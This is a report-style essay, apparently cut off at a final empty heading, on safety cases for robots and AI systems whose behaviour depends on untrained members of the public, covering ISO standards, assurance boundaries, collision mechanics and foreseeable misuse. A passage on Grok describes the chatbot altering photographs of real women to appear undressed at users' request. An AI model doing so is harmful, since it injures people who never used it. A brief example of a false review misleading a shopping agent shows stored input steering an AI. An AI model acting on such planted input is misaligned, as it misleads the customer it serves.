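# Assuring the safety of AI systems whose behaviour depends on untrained members of the public

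## Safety cases, trained workers and the public

Safety assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Much of its practice comes from factories and similar workplaces, where an employer chooses the people near a machine, instructs them and can send them away. Serving robots, driverless cars, customer-service chatbots and AI shopping agents work among people whom nobody has selected or trained, and the systems' behaviour depends partly on how those people act.

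On 14 November 2026, a child was standing in the aisle of a restaurant in South Korea as a serving robot approached carrying galbitang, a hot beef-rib soup. The child looked back for a moment while the robot kept moving, then turned to walk on and collided with it. Soup fell on the child's arm and caused second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중"* (김, 2026), citing what the parent told the broadcaster JTBC, adds that the hospital expects a year of outpatient treatment. The child did nothing unusual, since children often turn round in restaurant aisles.

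An engineer arguing beforehand that the robot could safely carry soup down that aisle might assume that the child will notice the robot, will stand still when it comes near, or has a parent within reach. Each of these is an assumption about the public, meaning a statement about how people will behave that has to be true for the argument to hold. Such assumptions can sound reasonable and still be false. In a shopping complex in Osaka, researchers tested a remotely operated robot that asked people in its path to step aside and moved off the other way if they didn't. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that children in unsupervised groups blocked it on purpose. A safety argument based on people making way when asked would have been wrong there.

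### What a safety case claims

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), splits the top claim into safety inside a defined operating context and safety outside it, and calls for a separate argument that the developer has defined the context well. The operating context, or operating domain, is the range of places, conditions and people for which the developer claims safety.

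For the soup robot, the top claim might be that it can deliver hot food in this restaurant, for as long as it is in service, without unacceptable risk to anyone there. Underneath would come something like this:

1. The description of the operating domain fits the restaurant as it really is, including who stands in the aisles at lunchtime.
2. Inside that domain, the developer has found the hazardous situations and dealt with each of them well enough.
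3. When conditions fall outside the domain, the robot stays safe anyway, for instance by stopping and waiting for staff.

Each claim needs its own evidence: counts of people in the aisles, spill and braking tests, trials in which conditions drift out of range.

Narrowing the domain to, say, "children accompanied by an adult" makes the aisle no safer if neither the robot's sensors nor a member of staff can tell a supervised child from an unsupervised one. The robot could not then respond safely to being outside its domain. It is also unclear whether the child in the aisle counted as accompanied, because a parent was in the restaurant but not necessarily within arm's reach.

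Two more terms come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose general standard for machine safety is ISO 12100. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the edition that a committee is now revising, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health. Hot soup on a moving tray is a hazard. So is the moving mass of the robot. (The definition is too narrow for a chatbot, which can cost people money or privacy without touching them. Robots can do this as well: Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, add deception, over-trust and loss of dignity to the harms that a designer of robots for homes and public places should worry about.)

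Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. ISO's draft revision, *Safety of machinery* (2025), breaks the probability into three factors, which show where people affect the risk. In symbols, R = f(S, P) and P = g(E, O, A), where R is the risk, S is the severity of the harm and P is its probability. E is people's exposure to the hazard, O is the occurrence of a hazardous event such as a collision, and A is the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Usually neither f nor g can be computed, and *Safety of machinery* notes that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible.

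E, O and A all depend on how people behave, including how often children wander into the aisle, whether they turn without looking and whether they can jump clear. The drafters tie A to skill, awareness of the risk, reflexes and experience of similar machines, and a small child has little of any of these. S depends much more on physical facts: the temperature of the soup, how much of it there is and how far it can fall. A developer can know a good deal about these facts even while knowing little about the people in the aisle.

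### The order of risk reduction

ISO 12100 requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order, called the three-step method. They begin with inherently safe design, which means changing the machine itself to remove or reduce a hazard. If that is impracticable or insufficient, they add safeguards, such as physical guards and devices that detect people. Finally, they describe any remaining risk in the information for use, which includes manuals, warnings, signs and recommended training. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to follow the same order.

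The order reflects how well each kind of measure lasts. A property of the machine tends to keep working, but guards break or people find a way round them, and people may not follow instructions at all.

The parent of the burned child suggested two changes, which belong to different steps. Loading the food lower down is a design change, and covering the bowls adds a guard. The parent did not ask for a sign reading "beware of the robot", which would have been information.

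In a workplace, the employer adds a further layer of protection. The 2010 edition lists safe working procedures, supervision, permit-to-work systems, protective equipment and training. Designers can rely on these measures only partly. Under the 2025 draft, they must allow for the relatively low reliability of training and similar measures, and must never treat training, experience or ability as a substitute for design or safeguarding where these are practicable. One could therefore object that a safety case loses very little without trained workers, since training already ranked last.

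The objection is right that design and safeguarding rank above training. But some risk always remains after both, and in a factory it falls on workers who are instructed and supervised, while in a restaurant it falls on whoever comes in to eat. Design and safeguarding also change when the public is present.

Information loses the most effect with the public, because the manual goes to the restaurant and the child never sees it. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) describes a case from Chaozhou, in southern China, where a serving robot knocked down a running child under four in March 2024 and cut the child's brow. The restaurant told the court that its staff had repeatedly reminded the mother to mind the child. If so, the warning reached the right adult and the child still ran. In Wuhan in June 2026, a robot dog outside a robot shop injured a two-year-old girl's forehead. A shop assistant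 said that staff normally remind children to keep their distance, but the family said that nobody had warned them. The shop now plans to put up a fence and mark out a separate play area, which amounts to moving from the third step, information, to the second.

Safeguards are more reliable, but not all of them are available. A factory can put a cage round a robot arm, but a robot that has to come to the table cannot work inside one. The remaining safeguards are mostly sensors that detect a person and make the robot slow down or stop. They work when the person comes into view early enough, but less well when a child changes direction at close range, and not at all if someone has switched them off. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot struck a glass panel after exhibition staff pressed "forward" instead of "back", and the fragments cut a visitor's ankle. According to 方, the manufacturer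 explained that the robot's obstacle sensors shut down when its visor was open, as it was at the time.

Inherently safe design suffers least, because much of it acts on S and asks nothing of the child. ISO's examples include limiting the mass and speed of moving parts, and hence their kinetic energy. Since that energy is ½mv², halving a robot's speed cuts it to a quarter, for attentive and inattentive people alike. Design has a limit of its own, though. Customers want the soup hot, so the burn hazard is part of the product. Here ISO's order of preference has some bite, because it places the safety of a machine ahead of its ability to do its job, its usability and its cost. An operator who took that seriously might let the robot carry the side dishes and leave the soup to a waiter. (Waiters spill soup too, so a careful safety case would compare the two.)

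### Workplaces and public places

ISO's *Robotics*, a working draft of a new robot standard, ISO 25874, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots can be used with people of any age or ability, and their use is not limited to industrial environments. The draft may change before anyone adopts it, but the distinction seems sound. It depends more on who controls access than on the machine. If a robot is moved from a closed warehouse to a shop, its motors and software stay the same, but its safety case loses most of what it could assume about people.

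Trained workers, like members of the public, can behave unpredictably around robots, and they are often trying to fix the robot when they get hurt. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. The causes included inattention and forgetfulness as well as inadequate safeguarding, and only about a fifth of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic running.

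Employers can influence how workers behave. Operators of industrial robots must take courses on the machine and its safety features, and employers expect them to follow strict protocols. Winfield and colleagues observed that people who use robots at home or in public get little more preparation than they would for a vacuum cleaner. They concluded that accidents with such robots would be much more common than industrial ones. They made this forecast when they knew of a single case of a shopping-mall robot injuring a child. The handful of newer cases here cannot show whether the forecast was right, because nobody seems to have counted how many robots are in service without incident.

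The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 distinguishes several groups between the trained worker and the toddler, for designers to consider separately. Operators of neighbouring machines probably understand the specific hazards. Office staff may not, but they know the site's safety procedures and which routes to take. Visitors and members of the public, including children, are likely to know very little about the hazards or the procedures. Restaurant staff do not fit neatly into any of these groups. An executive at a robot company told 方 that some of the businesses now putting robots into malls and exhibition halls train their own staff poorly, so a safety case that relies on "trained personnel" in a restaurant should include evidence that the staff there have been trained.

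### Who the people are, and how they act on the system

The operator is the organisation that runs the system in service, such as a restaurant. (European machinery law instead uses "operator" for a person who runs, cleans or repairs a machine.) A trained worker is someone whom an employer has instructed in the system's risks and who must follow workplace rules. Members of the public can have three roles. A customer uses the system on purpose, without training. A bystander is near the system but hasn't chosen to use it. A third party is neither using the system nor near it but is harmed through it, such as someone a fraudster cheats with a letter written by a chatbot.

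People move between these roles quickly. According to the girl's family, another child was steering the robot dog in Wuhan when it struck her. That child was a customer. The girl had been a bystander until she crouched down to play with the robot, after which her role is hard to classify. Distance can also make roles hard to classify. In November 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a delivery robot in Estonia had entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus, injuring nine people. A pedestrian beside the robot would be a bystander, but a passenger at the back of a bus who never saw it would be closer to a third party.

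Members of the public affect a system's behaviour through four input routes, which differ in speed and in how long their effects last.

| Input route | What the person does | How fast it acts | Does the change outlast the encounter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Stands, walks or reaches near the system | Usually within seconds | Usually not; it ends when the person moves away |
| Instruction | Speaks, types, presses a button or steers | Seconds to minutes | Usually not, though a purchase or a sent message stays done |
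| Stored record | Leaves something the system reads later, such as a review or a saved preference | Whenever the system next reads it | Yes, until someone corrects or deletes it |
| Training signal | Supplies ratings, conversations or behaviour from which the system learns | Often weeks or months | Yes, potentially in every copy of the retrained model |

A person can affect an AI system by several routes in a single encounter. A customer who stands in a delivery robot's path and tells it to wait affects it through both presence and instruction, and the developer may later train on the recording. Presence and instruction mostly affect people who are there at the time, but one person's conduct can also affect strangers through a stored record or a training signal. For example, a false product review that someone posts in March can mislead another customer's shopping agent in June. European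 law already restricts part of the training route for physical machines. Manufacturers must prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes the machine generates while learning.

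## Who is inside the assurance boundary

A person who steps into a robot's path matters to its safety case in several ways. The developer may have studied how such people move, may be counting on this one to step aside, and wants to avoid injuring them. The assurance boundary is the line between people whose conduct or interests a safety case takes into account and everyone else. To draw it, a developer has to answer four questions:

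- Whose behaviour does the developer model, meaning include in the search for hazards?
- Whose behaviour does the safety argument rely on?
- Whose harm counts against the system?
- Who has a say in how much risk is acceptable?

The same person can be inside the assurance boundary in one respect and outside it in another. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery robot that stopped on a curb cut, the ramp between the roadway and the pavement, and blocked a researcher who uses a wheelchair from getting off the road. After she posted about it, the company briefly withdrew the robot, but people also accused her of whining because no car had hit her.

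Suppose the robot stopped because it detected her, as its designers intended. In that case, they had modelled her behaviour, and if "harm" means a collision with the robot, they had counted harm to her too. But the safety argument relied on her going round the stopped robot, which she could not do. She had no say until afterwards. The soup robot's fallback of stopping and waiting for staff has the same weakness, because it is safe only where a stationary robot is in nobody's way.

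A developer can model people's behaviour without relying on it, for example by studying how children run about and then building a robot so light and slow that the running makes no difference. It is more worrying when a developer relies on behaviour without modelling it. A developer who has never watched a child in a restaurant may still need children to notice the robot, and developers often don't write such assumptions down.

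### Conduct that the operator cannot command

The main argument for bringing the public's conduct into a safety case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety claim holds only under stated conditions.
2. What members of the public do is one of those conditions.
3. The operator cannot command the public.
4. So the developer must either bound that conduct with evidence or make it harmless by design.

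The first premise seems obvious, but some people who work on home robots resist it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in Daejeon, South Korea, argues that a domestic humanoid is worth having only if it can work in uncontrolled surroundings. He treats children, visitors, pets and clutter as the baseline in a home, and argues that a robot that is safe only among healthy adults in standard rooms is not really a domestic robot. He seems right about the product, but the premise still holds, because "any home, with residents of any age" is also a stated condition, though a very hard one to support with evidence. His argument does rule out the easy remedy of narrowing the operating domain until the evidence fits.

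Paul Yu, who sits on the ISO working group for service robots, sets an equally broad aim. In Intertek's *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026), he lists children who suddenly run, people looking at their phones and people reaching out to touch the robot. He wants the robot to stay safe in all these situations, even when someone handles it "incorrectly". The aim is reasonable, but a safety case needs the list of specific behaviours because nobody can test "all situations".

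The second premise is true of some hazards but not others. To find out which, a developer can hold the machine fixed, vary what people do, and see whether the outcome changes. Customers' behaviour makes no difference to a battery that catches fire while charging in a locked room, but the outcome of a collision nearly always depends on what the person was doing. Where conduct does matter, it differs from conditions such as rain or a wet floor because people react to the robot. Lee's main complaint about machine-centred safety is that the robot changes what the person does, and the person in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next.

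*Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes an imagined accident in an airport. A humanoid robot is carrying luggage behind a semi-autonomous powered wheelchair. A woman blocks its way, so it gently touches her shoulder, as its social rules prescribe. She turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. It throws out its arms, hits a passer-by and topples towards the wheelchair, which jerks forward to avoid it and rolls over an older person's foot. The scenario is not evidence of how often such accidents happen. But each machine in it behaves roughly as designed, and the argument for the shoulder-touching rule fails because it relied on the woman stepping calmly aside.

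The third premise is the most doubtful. Operators do influence the public. A museum can limit how many people it lets in, a waiter can walk beside the robot, and traffic law makes the behaviour of drivers and pedestrians far more regular. Employers also don't fully control their workers, as the accidents among trained workers show. The contrast between commanding workers and merely hoping the public will behave as expected is therefore too sharp.

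A weaker premise still holds, which is that the operator may count only on influence it can demonstrate in this place and with these people. If a waiter's presence halves the number of children who run in front of the robot, the operator can claim that reduction in the safety case. It can't claim that a sign works there because signs generally do. Influence can also make things worse. In another of Salvini and colleagues' scenarios, a crowd of teenagers approaches the humanoid to touch it because it looks cute, and the robot has to stop. By choosing a friendly face, the company influenced the public in a way that its safety engineers would not have wanted.

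A small calculation shows how the two routes in the conclusion trade off. Let p be the share of encounters in which someone acts in a way the design does not make harmless, and let q be the chance that such an encounter ends in injury. If all other encounters are harmless, the injury rate per encounter is p × q. Suppose the developer wants no more than one injury in a million encounters, and q is one in a hundred. Then p can be at most one in ten thousand. To support that figure with 95% confidence by observation alone, the developer would have to watch about 30,000 encounters without seeing the dangerous behaviour. (By the rule of three, zero events in n independent trials puts the upper limit on the event's probability at about 3/n.) If a slower robot reduces q to one in a thousand, p can rise to one in a thousand, and about 3,000 encounters are enough.

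The calculation somewhat overstates the value of observation, because the observed encounters have to resemble future ones, and a quiet month in one restaurant is weak evidence about the school holidays in another. The developer also needs evidence for q, but a physical property of the robot is usually easier to measure than the habits of strangers. The conclusion also omits the option of keeping the robot away from the place altogether.

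### Pedestrians in the service-robot standard

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), is the safety standard for personal care robots, which help people at close quarters. It mainly covers hazards of human care, but extends, where appropriate, to domestic animals and property. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini's group argues that the standard has no requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and that it implicitly treats homes and offices as if they presented the same hazards as public places.

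The critique names three features of public places that make a difference: crowds, social norms (including how close people expect others to come) and misbehaviour. Crowds most directly upset the usual approach of stopping the robot whenever someone comes near. This may be safe in a living room, but in a railway station the robot may never move again, or it may stop suddenly in front of people hurrying for a train. Salvini and colleagues go further and suggest that contact is unavoidable in a dense crowd, and may even be desirable if it lets the robot move with the flow. A safety case would then need to specify how hard the robot may touch people who never agreed to contact.

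A designer who follows both the 2014 edition and ISO 12100, the general machinery standard, must still take pedestrians into account, because the current revision of ISO 12100 requires designers to consider visitors and children. But a requirement to consider people is much weaker than a contact limit or a test, which a standard for a particular type of machine can add.

ISO has been revising the standard. The draft it put to a vote, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), replaces "personal care" with "service" in the title and covers both personal and professional use. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, treats wearable robots in detail, and drops the clauses on robots that carry people. Its clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots are relevant to bystanders.

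Other parts of the draft still put the user at the centre. It cites a standard on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, and a footnote tells designers to check whether that standard's figures suit the robot's "intended users", especially elderly people and children. A child who happens to be in the shop is not an intended user. The draft also defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, so the definition leaves out the person being touched. It sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so it would not cover a delivery robot while it crosses a street.

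Lee objects that the revision lacks binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise between person and robot. The drafters have not ignored the matter, since the draft's table of contents lists verification and validation under both autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots. His objection is still valid if those sections do not set a pass-or-fail test that covers the range of people a robot will meet.

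In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft of the new ISO 13482 as in its approval phase, and the 2014 edition had not yet been replaced. Intertek, a testing company, already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar notice *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The name is consistent with publication in 2026 but does not confirm it.

### How hard a robot may hit a bystander

If some contact is unavoidable, the natural procedure is for the developer to find the points where the robot would touch a passer-by, estimate the injury at each, and then change the robot's shape, its speed or what it does after the impact. Children and adults need separate estimates, because an edge that hits an adult's thigh may hit a small child's face.

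Existing injury data are poorly suited to assessing collisions between mobile robots and people. Salvini and colleagues point out that most of the data come from robot arms with moving masses of up to 24 kg (some reach 67 kg) at 2 to 18 metres per second. Mobile robots weigh between 20 and 250 kg, travel at up to about 2 metres per second and mostly hit people's legs. Car-crash data involve speeds about ten times higher.

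Injury measures also disagree. In tests with robot arms, some impacts rated minor by an acceleration-based head-injury measure were rated serious by chest compression. One line of that research concluded that injuries are unavoidable once a robot's mass exceeds 16 kg, which would mean such a robot had to move at almost zero speed near people. Yet other tests had mobile robots of 80, 100 and 200 kg hit dummies representing children aged six and ten, at 0.55 and 1.66 metres per second. The probability of injury was low, both for minor injuries such as a single broken rib and for moderate ones.

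Some elementary mechanics helps to explain how a 200 kg robot can strike a child without doing much damage, and also when it will. If a robot of mass m hits a stationary person of mass M who is free to move, the energy available to deform the two of them is

E = ½ · mM/(m + M) · v²

where v is the robot's speed. For a child of 20 kg and a robot at 1.66 metres per second, E is about 22 joules if the robot weighs 80 kg and 25 joules if it weighs 200 kg. The extra 120 kg hardly matters, because the child gets pushed away. With the child's back against a wall, nothing moves away, and the robot's whole kinetic energy has to go somewhere: about 110 joules for the lighter robot and 276 for the heavier one, plus whatever the motors add if they keep driving. So a reassuring result for a child in open space does not carry over to a child in a corner or a packed corridor.

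It does not carry over to faster robots either. Han and colleagues report that Pennsylvania, which defines delivery robots as pedestrians, lets them weigh 500 pounds unloaded and travel at 12 miles per hour. A robot at both limits would have nearly twelve times the kinetic energy of the heaviest and fastest robot in the dummy tests. It would also travel just below 20 km/h, the speed above which ISO 13482 no longer applies.

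The child tests measure injury only to the head, neck and chest, so they cannot detect a crushed foot or a hip broken in a fall. Severity also depends on the person, more than the soup example suggested. Salvini and colleagues remark that a robot landing on a frail person's foot causes a serious injury, while someone in ski boots might have only a minor one. A developer who tests only against a healthy adult has in effect left frail people outside the assurance boundary, even if many of them walk past the robot.

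A robot that passes every collision test could still injure someone without touching them, for example by startling them into a fall. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a study of a robot that would guide people to a therapy room, every group the researchers consulted worried that residents might fall on the way. The researchers noted that any unexpected fright could endanger residents.

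Other harms involve no bodily injury. *Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) urges policymakers to look beyond physical safety, and *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support people's wellbeing, finds that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. The 2024 draft has a clause on mental stress. Including these harms makes safety harder to demonstrate, because a developer can measure the force of a bump much more easily than distress, and a claim that nobody can test adds little to a safety case. This difficulty is a reason to state such harms separately, with whatever evidence exists, rather than leave them out.

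### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Salvini and colleagues sort the people around a robot by how much they control it and how they benefit from it. The driver of a robotic wheelchair partly controls it and benefits directly. Customers of a humanoid shop robot benefit without controlling its movements. Passers-by have no control and may benefit only indirectly, as when a robot cleans the station they walk through.

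Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, offer a more general scheme with three roles: those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. One person may fill all three roles. Someone who lives alone and buys a robot vacuum cleaner makes the decision, gets the benefit and risks tripping over it. With a pavement robot, the company and the city decide, the company and its customers benefit, and pedestrians bear much of the risk. Hermansson and Hansson treat it as a warning sign when the people who decide also gain from other people's exposure.

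An ordinary safety case can miss this, because it may add up risk without identifying who bears it. Suppose that delivery robots replace vans and a town's yearly injuries fall from ten to six, but injuries to wheelchair users rise from one to four. Porter, Habli, McDermid and colleagues (2023), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the structure of a safety case to deal with such cases. Their argument has branches for benefit, harm and respect for people's autonomy, followed by an assessment of whether benefits, remaining risks and constraints are distributed fairly across everyone affected. The developer in this example would have to justify the increase in injuries to wheelchair users, and could not simply cite the lower total.

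How much say exposed people should have is less clear. A veto for every exposed person would have stopped the vans as well as the robots. A more modest demand is that people from the exposed groups take part while the design can still change. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would make them compete for space on the pavement. They also interviewed eight robotics practitioners, who said that problems often arise because companies deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. The researchers then held four workshops, where they paired members of the two groups to design an accessible robot.

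The study makes a good case that such people know of hazards that developers overlook, like the blocked curb cut. It does not measure whether robots designed this way injure or obstruct fewer people, and the workshops were held by video call rather than on pavements. The disabled interviewees were also young, averaging about 32.

That matters because Lee sees the largest gap in the representation of different ages. He says that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, have no systematic representation in the groups that write the standard. Engineers have to choose whose walking speed to use as the baseline when they decide how much warning a robot should give, and Lee considers this a value judgment as well as a technical one. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* asked for testing on a broad cross-section of people. Such testing can reveal that a robot frightens people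 who walk with a frame, but it doesn't replace representation, because someone with authority on the committee has to insist that this counts as a failure.

### A pedestrian, a passenger and a person in a photograph

The four questions give quite different answers for three people who might all come to harm through an AI system.

| Person | Should the developer model their behaviour? | Does safety usually rely on it? | Does their harm count? | Do they usually have a say? |
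|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian beside a delivery robot | Yes | Often, if the robot needs people to make way | Yes | Little, mostly by complaint |
| Passenger in a bus that the robot might hit | Hardly; where they sit or stand affects the injury | No | Yes | No |
| Person whose photograph a chatbot's user alters | Only slightly | It should not | Yes | Rarely, and seldom beforehand |

Most developers would put pedestrians inside the boundary without prompting. Bus passengers show why closeness to the robot is a poor test of who belongs there. Harm to passengers counts, but almost nothing they do affects whether a crash like the one in Estonia happens, so there is little about them to model. Bus drivers differ because the safety argument may depend on them braking in time. A developer who made a single list of "people who interact with the robot" might well include the driver and forget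 the passengers.

When someone uses an AI system to alter a photograph of another person, the user and the person harmed are different people. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people, many of them women, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. The people pictured did not have to use Grok or even know that it existed. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. Many of these cases might not count as harm under ISO's narrow definition.

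Here the conduct to model is the user's. X's first response was to limit image editing in public replies to paying subscribers, which narrowed the set of people who could give the instruction and left the rest to their good behaviour. Later it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. In terms of the argument about conduct, the subscription limit tries to influence people, while the block tries to make the instruction harmless whoever gives it. (A block can fail too, of course, and needs its own tests.)

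If distant people count, one workable way to limit the list is to include a harm only if the system could have avoided it by behaving differently while still in service. Grok could have refused the edit, and a delivery robot could have waited at the kerb. If a serving robot replaces a waiter, however, the job is lost because the restaurant uses a robot at all, however carefully it drives. That loss is real, but few engineers would call it a safety failure, and under this rule it is a matter for employment policy.

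Giving the person in the photograph a say is harder than counting the harm to them. The chatbot could ask its user to confirm that the person has agreed, but users who mean to humiliate someone will tick the box anyway. The safeguard would rely on the honesty of the people who create the hazard. Refusing all such edits of recognisable people avoids this problem, but it also turns away some users who do have permission.

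## Reasonably foreseeable misuse and who answers for it

On 2 December 2026, a European ban took effect on AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley, a company that never intended its system for this purpose can still break the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the design and the system lacks adequate safeguards, taking "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account. A company that offers an image-editing chatbot in the EU can therefore no longer defend itself merely by blaming the users who requested the images.

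Reasonably foreseeable misuse is, roughly, use that the designer did not intend but could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Standards and laws word the idea differently, and the wording affects which people a developer has to plan for.

### The definitions compared

ISO 12100 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in relation to what the designer intended. European machinery law defines it in relation to the instructions for use. Pilz (2009), a maker of safety controls, quotes that definition, and the 2023 Machinery Regulation keeps it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses the system's "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

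| | ISO 12100 | EU machinery law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the use depart from? | What the designer intended | The instructions for use | The intended purpose |
| What must it result from? | "readily predictable human behaviour" | "readily predictable human behaviour" | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or interaction with other systems |

Outsiders can read instructions and advertisements, but they can't easily check what a designer intended. If a provider advertises a robot with pictures of children hugging it, hugging is arguably part of the intended purpose, so the provider can hardly call it misuse.

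"Readily" suggests that the prediction is easy, whereas "reasonably" leaves open how hard the provider should have looked. Someone at a desk might not predict that children will race a serving robot to the kitchen, but they would see it after a week in the restaurant. A court might well treat the two words as equivalent. The AI Act differs more clearly in mentioning other systems, which covers a customer's shopping agent sending a shop's chatbot something no person would have typed.

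None of the definitions specifies who must foresee the misuse. That person should be a competent developer who has looked into the matter, since otherwise a company could reduce its duties by staying ignorant. The definitions also don't specify what evidence to use, though the surrounding rules give some guidance. Under ISO 12100, designers are to consult the accident history of similar machines, but not to infer a low risk from a clean record. The standard also lists behaviour to consider, including reflexes when something goes wrong, lapses of concentration, taking the easiest way through a task, and the behaviour of children. CEN and CENELEC (2021), two European standards bodies, leave it to each product's committee to take users' behaviour into account.

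"Misuse" is a slightly unfortunate word here. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, published by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work, treats it as the expected use of a product, as opposed to its intended use.

All three definitions concern "use", so they leave out people who are affected by a machine without using it. The child whom the soup robot burned in South Korea was not using the robot and so could not have misused it. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100 lists unintended behaviour alongside misuse, but the heading refers to the behaviour of "the operator". European machinery law has a better term, "exposed person", which means anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, whether or not they use the machine.

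Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks that may arise in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to evaluate further risks that appear in data collected once a system is in service. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Oddly, its clause on adopting countermeasures refers back only to the risks of intended use. Providers shouldn't rely much on this omission, because a separate article requires human oversight to cover foreseeable misuse too.

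Article 9 does not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. (The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the same dates.) According to Cooley, the amendment also means that most high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's definition will therefore matter less for robots than its wording suggests. An ordinary restaurant chatbot is not on the high-risk list.

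### Play, absurd orders, protest and attack

Members of the public do many things to delivery robots that the designers did not plan for, but only some of these actions meet the definition of misuse.

| Kind of conduct | Example | Is it misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A customer opens the lid and takes out lunch | No |
| Error | A customer shuts the lid on a finger | Usually not, because the customer was trying to use the robot as intended |
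| Misuse | A customer stands on the robot to reach a high shelf | Yes, if people predictably do this |
| Play | A child rides on the robot, or blocks it for fun | Riding is; blocking is hardly "use" |
| Protest | Someone blocks the robot because they object to it | No, for the same reason |
| Attack | Someone kicks the robot over | Often excluded, even when predictable |

A developer has to look for hazards in every row, so the labels do little harm unless someone uses them to exclude a kind of conduct from that search. Attacks are excluded most often. Medical-device standards separate foreseeable misuse from "abnormal use", which, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, includes sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information. A hospital technician who disables the alarms on a respirator is an example of abnormal use. The definition depends partly on what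 the manufacturer can still control, a criterion that puzzles the Johner Institute. What a manufacturer can control is indeed different from what it can predict.

Some attacks are easier to predict than honest mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) describes how someone kicked over a delivery robot 18 days after the robots arrived in the city, where vandals had decapitated the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in 2015. A resident later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that one would have to assume two robots a year would end up in the river. His figure is more a joke than an estimate, but a developer who left attacks out of the hazard analysis would look careless. The Machinery Regulation likewise requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous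 situation.

A child playing with a robot is an easy case in practice, even though only some play meets the definition of misuse. Everyone who designs for public places knows that children play, and field researchers have recorded it in detail. The developer must plan for children who ride on the robot or block it.

An absurd order is harder to classify. Suppose a customer asks a restaurant's voice assistant for thousands of cups of water, as pranksters have done at fast-food chains. Under ISO's wording this is probably misuse, since no designer intended it. Under the AI Act's wording, it could be argued that the request falls within the assistant's purpose, which is to take orders. Either way, the system should require a member of staff to confirm any order above a set quantity. The customer's intent doesn't change this, because a slip of the tongue or a speech-recognition error can produce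 the same order.

Protest is the least familiar case. For months, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, stood in front of Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia when she had the time. She was protesting against companies that replace human delivery workers, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). On 14 October 2026, police asked her to let a robot complete its delivery and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she repeatedly refused. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she plans to contest the charge and keep protesting.

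Marvin was not using the robot, so she was not misusing it, and she had not made an error. But her conduct was highly predictable, since she had done the same thing for months and film of it had circulated online. A safety case for these robots has to cover a person who stands in the way, understands the situation and will not move. None of the accounts mentions an injury, so the robot seems to have handled her safely by staying where it was, although she did disrupt the delivery.

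### Whether an arrest can replace a design measure

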